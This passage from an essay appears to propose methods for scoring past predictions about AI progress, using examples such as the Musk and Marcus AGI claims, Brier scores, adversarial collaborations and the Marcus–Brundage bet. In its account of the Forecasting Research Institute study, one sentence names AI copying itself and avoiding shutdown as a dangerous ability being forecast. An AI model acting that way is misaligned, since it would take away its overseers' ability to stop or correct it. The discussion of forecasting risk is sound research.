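Finally, the judges grade the author's stated reason separately, as supported, contradicted or untested. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, has an example. Some forecasters expected scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, to rise from 72% to around 90% in 2025. They argued that developers were training specifically for the benchmark, and that scores usually climb quickly once they start to rise. Epoch AI's reviewer thought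 these arguments were broadly right, but the best score ended up near 80%.

The reviewer doubted that faulty questions had lowered the scores, because other analyses had put the error rate at 5% to 10%. But in February 2026 OpenAI reported that it had audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found faulty tests in at least 59.4%. That is at least 16% of all 500, so faulty questions may explain much of the shortfall. Judges will probably have to revise verdicts on reasons more often than verdicts on outcomes.

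### Three claims

In 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". Marcus, in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, predicted that this wouldn't happen by the end of 2025. He offered to bet on it, and an investor offered to raise the stake to $10 million. Both claims concern the same event, so a scorer can assign one to each camp and score them the same way.

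Coders might read "smarter than any one human" as better than the best person at every kind of mental work, or as better than any single person at most kinds. If they also suggested "knows about more subjects than any one person", they would drop that reading because GPT-4's MMLU results had arguably met it in 2023.

The deadline is 31 December 2025. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 57% on their scale of how closely an AI matches a well-educated adult. The rules might allow three extra months for "around", but in March 2026 the best AI score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that ordinary people had completed, was 0.5%. Both judges would very probably mark Musk's claim false and Marcus's true.

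The coders might read "my guess" and "probably" as a probability between 55% and 80%, which would give Musk a Brier score between 0.30 and 0.64. If Marcus was 95% sure, he gets 0.0025. A reference forecaster who gave every unprecedented milestone a 10% chance of arriving on its announced date would get 0.01. Musk did much worse than that. Marcus was right, but he gets little credit for skill on this claim because he barely improved on the reference forecast.

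Musk's main reason was that the hardware available for AI was growing tenfold about every nine months. This looks like a large exaggeration. Nvidia, which made most of the chips, increased its data-centre revenue about 2.4-fold in the year to January 2025, and improvements in each chip wouldn't have made up the difference.

One example of a claim about understanding is Marcus's statement from January 2020 that current systems "have no real sense of time, or place, or causality". Because it is in the present tense, the judges would grade it as a description of systems like GPT-2, with no deadline. The coders would probably list the same three readings as for "it doesn't understand". As a claim about behaviour, it was true at least of GPT-2. Judging it as a claim about how the systems work would require studies of their internal computations, which Marcus's examples don't provide. No test result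 could settle it as a claim about meaning or experience.

The judges therefore count the claim as ungradeable and note that it was true of GPT-2's behaviour. If a proponent had written that GPT-4 "really understands" cause and effect, they would have to treat that claim the same way and couldn't count the model's good answers as proof.

### Reporting a range

Suppose a scorer samples 100 claims this way, 50 from each camp. Of these, 40 can be graded, and 24 of those 40 are true. The camps are labeled A and B in the invented results below because either could be the skeptics.

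| | Claims | Gradeable | True | True, as a share of gradeable claims | Possible share of all claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camp A | 50 | 12 | 9 | 75% | 18% to 94% |
| Camp B | 50 | 28 | 15 | 54% | 30% to 74% |
| Both | 100 | 40 | 24 | 60% | 24% to 84% |

The headline figure would be 60%, but it leaves out 60 claims. Depending on how many of those are true, the total could be anywhere from 24 to 84 of the 100.

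*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a paper from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains this kind of range with a die. Suppose you know that one side has a star and that three others might. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and at most 4/6, and a single number would not show how little you know. The lower figure is called belief and the upper one plausibility. In the invented sample, they are 24% and 84%.

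Camp A has the higher percentage for gradeable claims, but it made fewer than half as many of them as the other camp, and the two ranges for all claims overlap almost completely. The percentages for gradeable claims are therefore not enough to show that camp A predicts better. It may have been more accurate, or it may have made clear claims only when it was sure.

Another reason to publish each camp's count of ungradeable claims is that leaving them out lets forecasters be vague without hurting their record. Tetlock (2015) says in *Edge Master Class 2015* that vagueness protects pundits' credibility with their followers when events surprise them. Some organisations already record ungradeable claims. Prieto (2022) reviewed forecasts by Open Philanthropy's own staff, who could mark a forecast as "not assessed" instead of true or false.

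### Designing a test with an opponent

For new claims, the two sides can avoid much of this work by agreeing on the test beforehand. In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together, usually with a neutral arbiter, and publish the result whatever it shows.

*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations. Most found the work harder than an ordinary project but thought it produced better research. Of the 29, 27 said they would do it again, though some only under particular circumstances. One scholar said the opponents had to agree at the start on what a good study looked like, instead of arguing afterwards about data one side had collected. One arbiter analysed the data and wrote up the results without knowing which experimental condition was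 which.

Adversarial collaboration was much less effective at making people concede. About 34% of respondents said someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and the rest said it was complicated. Nobody said the results favoured the other side. Isch and colleagues know of no adversarial collaboration in which one side openly admitted complete defeat. These were the successful projects, since everyone who replied came from one that had finished or nearly finished. Someone other than the opponents should therefore announce the verdict.

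The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to find questions on which two camps disagreed and whose answers would bring their views closer. In spring 2023 the institute recruited 11 people who were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (roughly, human extinction or the collapse of civilisation) and 11 who weren't. The second group was sceptical of the danger but not of AI's abilities, as both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would exceed people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. Over eight weeks, the participants looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

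One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points for a typical pair. The groups' forecasts also changed little during the project. The median estimate of catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% in the worried group and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% in the other.

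The result was still useful because it showed that near-term economic effects and many of the abilities people argue about wouldn't change either group's mind much, and that each group was waiting for different evidence. The institute also explains why no single question is likely to do much better. If the groups roughly agreed on what the answer to a question would be, and that answer would bring them together, they would already disagree less.

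### The Marcus–Brundage bet

On 30 December 2024 Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October, agreed on what AI would have to do by the end of 2027. Marcus had been offering bets on AGI since at least June 2022, when Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000*, challenged Musk. Under the terms that Marcus published, Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of these ten tasks:

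1. Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and answer questions about its plot and characters.
2. Answer similar questions about a new novel.
3. Write biographies and obituaries as good as those in the New York Times, without inventing facts.
4. Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code.
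7. Write "Pulitzer-caliber" books, both fiction and non-fiction.
8. Write "Oscar-caliber" screenplays.
9. Make "paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber" scientific discoveries.
10. Convert mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

Some of the bet's terms are precise. The date and the number of tasks are fixed, and each task may use about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. Marcus staked $2,000 and Brundage $20,000, so at face value the bet made sense for Brundage only if he was at least 91% (20/22) sure of winning. But the odds are a loose guide to what either man believed, because both promised to give their stakes to charity whatever happened, and the result mainly decides who picks the charities. The terms also include a warning not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

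The bet also has a reference forecast. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance. If Marcus wins, a forecast of 91% for Brundage gets a Brier score of 0.83 and the Metaculus forecast gets 0.03. If Brundage wins, the scores are 0.01 and 0.69.

Most of the remaining vagueness concerns how good the work has to be. Brundage needs eight tasks to win, and only seven don't mention a prize, so the judges would have to accept at least one AI book, screenplay or discovery as prize-caliber. A small difference in their generosity could matter a lot. If AI had done the other seven tasks and the judges had an independent 20% chance of accepting each prize task, he would win 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the time. At 5% each, he would win 14% of the time.

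Expert readers don't share a clear standard for "Pulitzer-caliber". In 2012 the Pulitzer jury nominated three works of fiction, and the board chose none of them. "Nobel-caliber" is even harder to judge, because the Nobel committees often wait decades to see whether a discovery was important, and the judges will have months. All three prize tasks must also be done "with little or no human involvement", so the procedure needs a limit on how much involvement is allowed. In *Nobel Prizes and The AI Hype Hall of Fame*, Marcus expects AI to help future laureates but doubts that it will soon "conceive of and execute Nobel-caliber work" alone. He objects that people still make some of the choices when they work with Google's AI co-scientist. On his reading, a discovery might not count if a person had chosen the question.

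The criteria for the tasks without prizes also have gaps. Testing cannot prove that 10,000 lines of code contain no bugs, and professional programmers don't meet that standard. The judges will have to decide whether "bug-free" means containing no bugs at all or being as reliable as good professional work.

Marcus and Brundage handled these gaps by giving the judges "broad discretion". That makes a verdict likely, but the verdict depends on people they hadn't named when they published the terms. Alexander and Vitor had at least named Gwern before their bet began.

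They did tighten the mathematics task after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it. Under a clarification he worked out with Ernest Davis, the AI must convert 20 out of 20 proofs from different areas, using only results already in computer-readable libraries or reachable by reading a limited number of extra pages. They left the page limit "TBA". The new rule is much clearer and very strict. An AI that converts 95% of such proofs correctly would pass only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

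Other forecasters describe quality more exactly. In *AI and Its Consequences*, Khoja gives a 40% chance that an AI will be able to judge whether a chess player broke the rule that you must move a piece you touch. The AI must miss fewer than 1% of blatant violations and give reasonable justifications in over 90% of ambiguous cases. For matters of taste, Planned Obsolescence uses a named work as the standard, requiring a text-adventure game that the forecaster considers as good as *Counterfeit Monkey*. The verdict still depends on one person's taste, but everyone knows which games are being compared.

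Marcus and Brundage could similarly have readers rate AI novels alongside forthcoming human ones, without telling them which are which, and require the AI novels to be rated as highly as the books that later become Pulitzer finalists. I don't know of an equally good fix for discoveries, where the judges can't hide what a result is or wait to see what it leads to.

Marcus and Brundage agree that eight successes would be strong evidence of general intelligence, but they don't say that seven would be strong evidence against it. That would be an odd claim, since hardly any person could do seven of these tasks. A win for Marcus may therefore show little about whether AGI has arrived.

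### Objections to the procedure

A bad test of a prediction can be worse than none, because people remember the number and forget what it measured. The commenter who predicted that no model would pass 80% in every MMLU subject looks right largely because the virology section has a faulty answer key. A table that marked this prediction only as "correct" would mislead readers about what models knew.

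When nobody turns a claim into a specific test, people still judge it by impression, and each camp declares victory. A scorer can have a skeptic and a proponent each propose a test, print the original claim next to both, and report both results. This works only if the two sides can name some observation that bears on the claim. They can't do that for the view that words mean nothing to a machine however well it uses them, so the scorer should leave that claim ungraded.

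The most important claims may also be the hardest to grade. A scorer can easily check next year's test results, but claims about extinction or the nature of intelligence mostly can't be graded. To stop trivial claims from dominating, the coders could rate each claim's importance before anyone grades it, and the scorer could report the important ones separately. No scoring method can replace evidence that doesn't exist yet, but opponents can look for earlier events that bear on a distant claim. The Forecasting Research Institute's 5% suggests this may achieve little, even with capable people and eight weeks of work.

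Another problem is that few claims are independent. Musk's claim and Marcus's denial, for example, are separate entries in a table but concern the same event. In the invented sample, 24 true claims out of 40 would give a margin of error of about 15 percentage points if the claims were independent. But suppose the 40 claims fall into eight groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5 between the verdicts within a group. They would carry only as much information as 40/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 13, independent claims, and the margin would grow to about 26 points.

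Grouping related claims and widening the margin deals with the obvious cases. But the scorer has to estimate how correlated the claims are, and even the Forecasting Research Institute says it doesn't know how closely its own questions are related. A deeper problem is that nearly all claims about language models since 2019 depend partly on how much models would improve as they got larger and were trained further. That development has happened only once, so a camp that guessed right about it will have many hits, and no statistical correction can show whether it was skilful or lucky.

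Coders also know what happened after a prediction was made. Someone who reads a 2021 claim that models "will never reason" has seen what later models can do, and may interpret the claim to fit that. Removing the author's name doesn't remove this knowledge, and many coders will recognise a famous quotation anyway. The scorer can mix in invented claims that say the opposite, require coders to justify each interpretation with text written before the outcome was known, and ask them afterwards whether they recognised the author. If coders interpreted the recognised claims noticeably differently, the scorer can report the results without them.

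These checks can reveal hindsight, but the only way to eliminate it is to have coders list the readings before anyone knows the outcome. It is too late for claims about GPT-4, but coders can still do it for Marcus's forecast about image generators at the end of 2027 and for the many predictions that come due by 2030.
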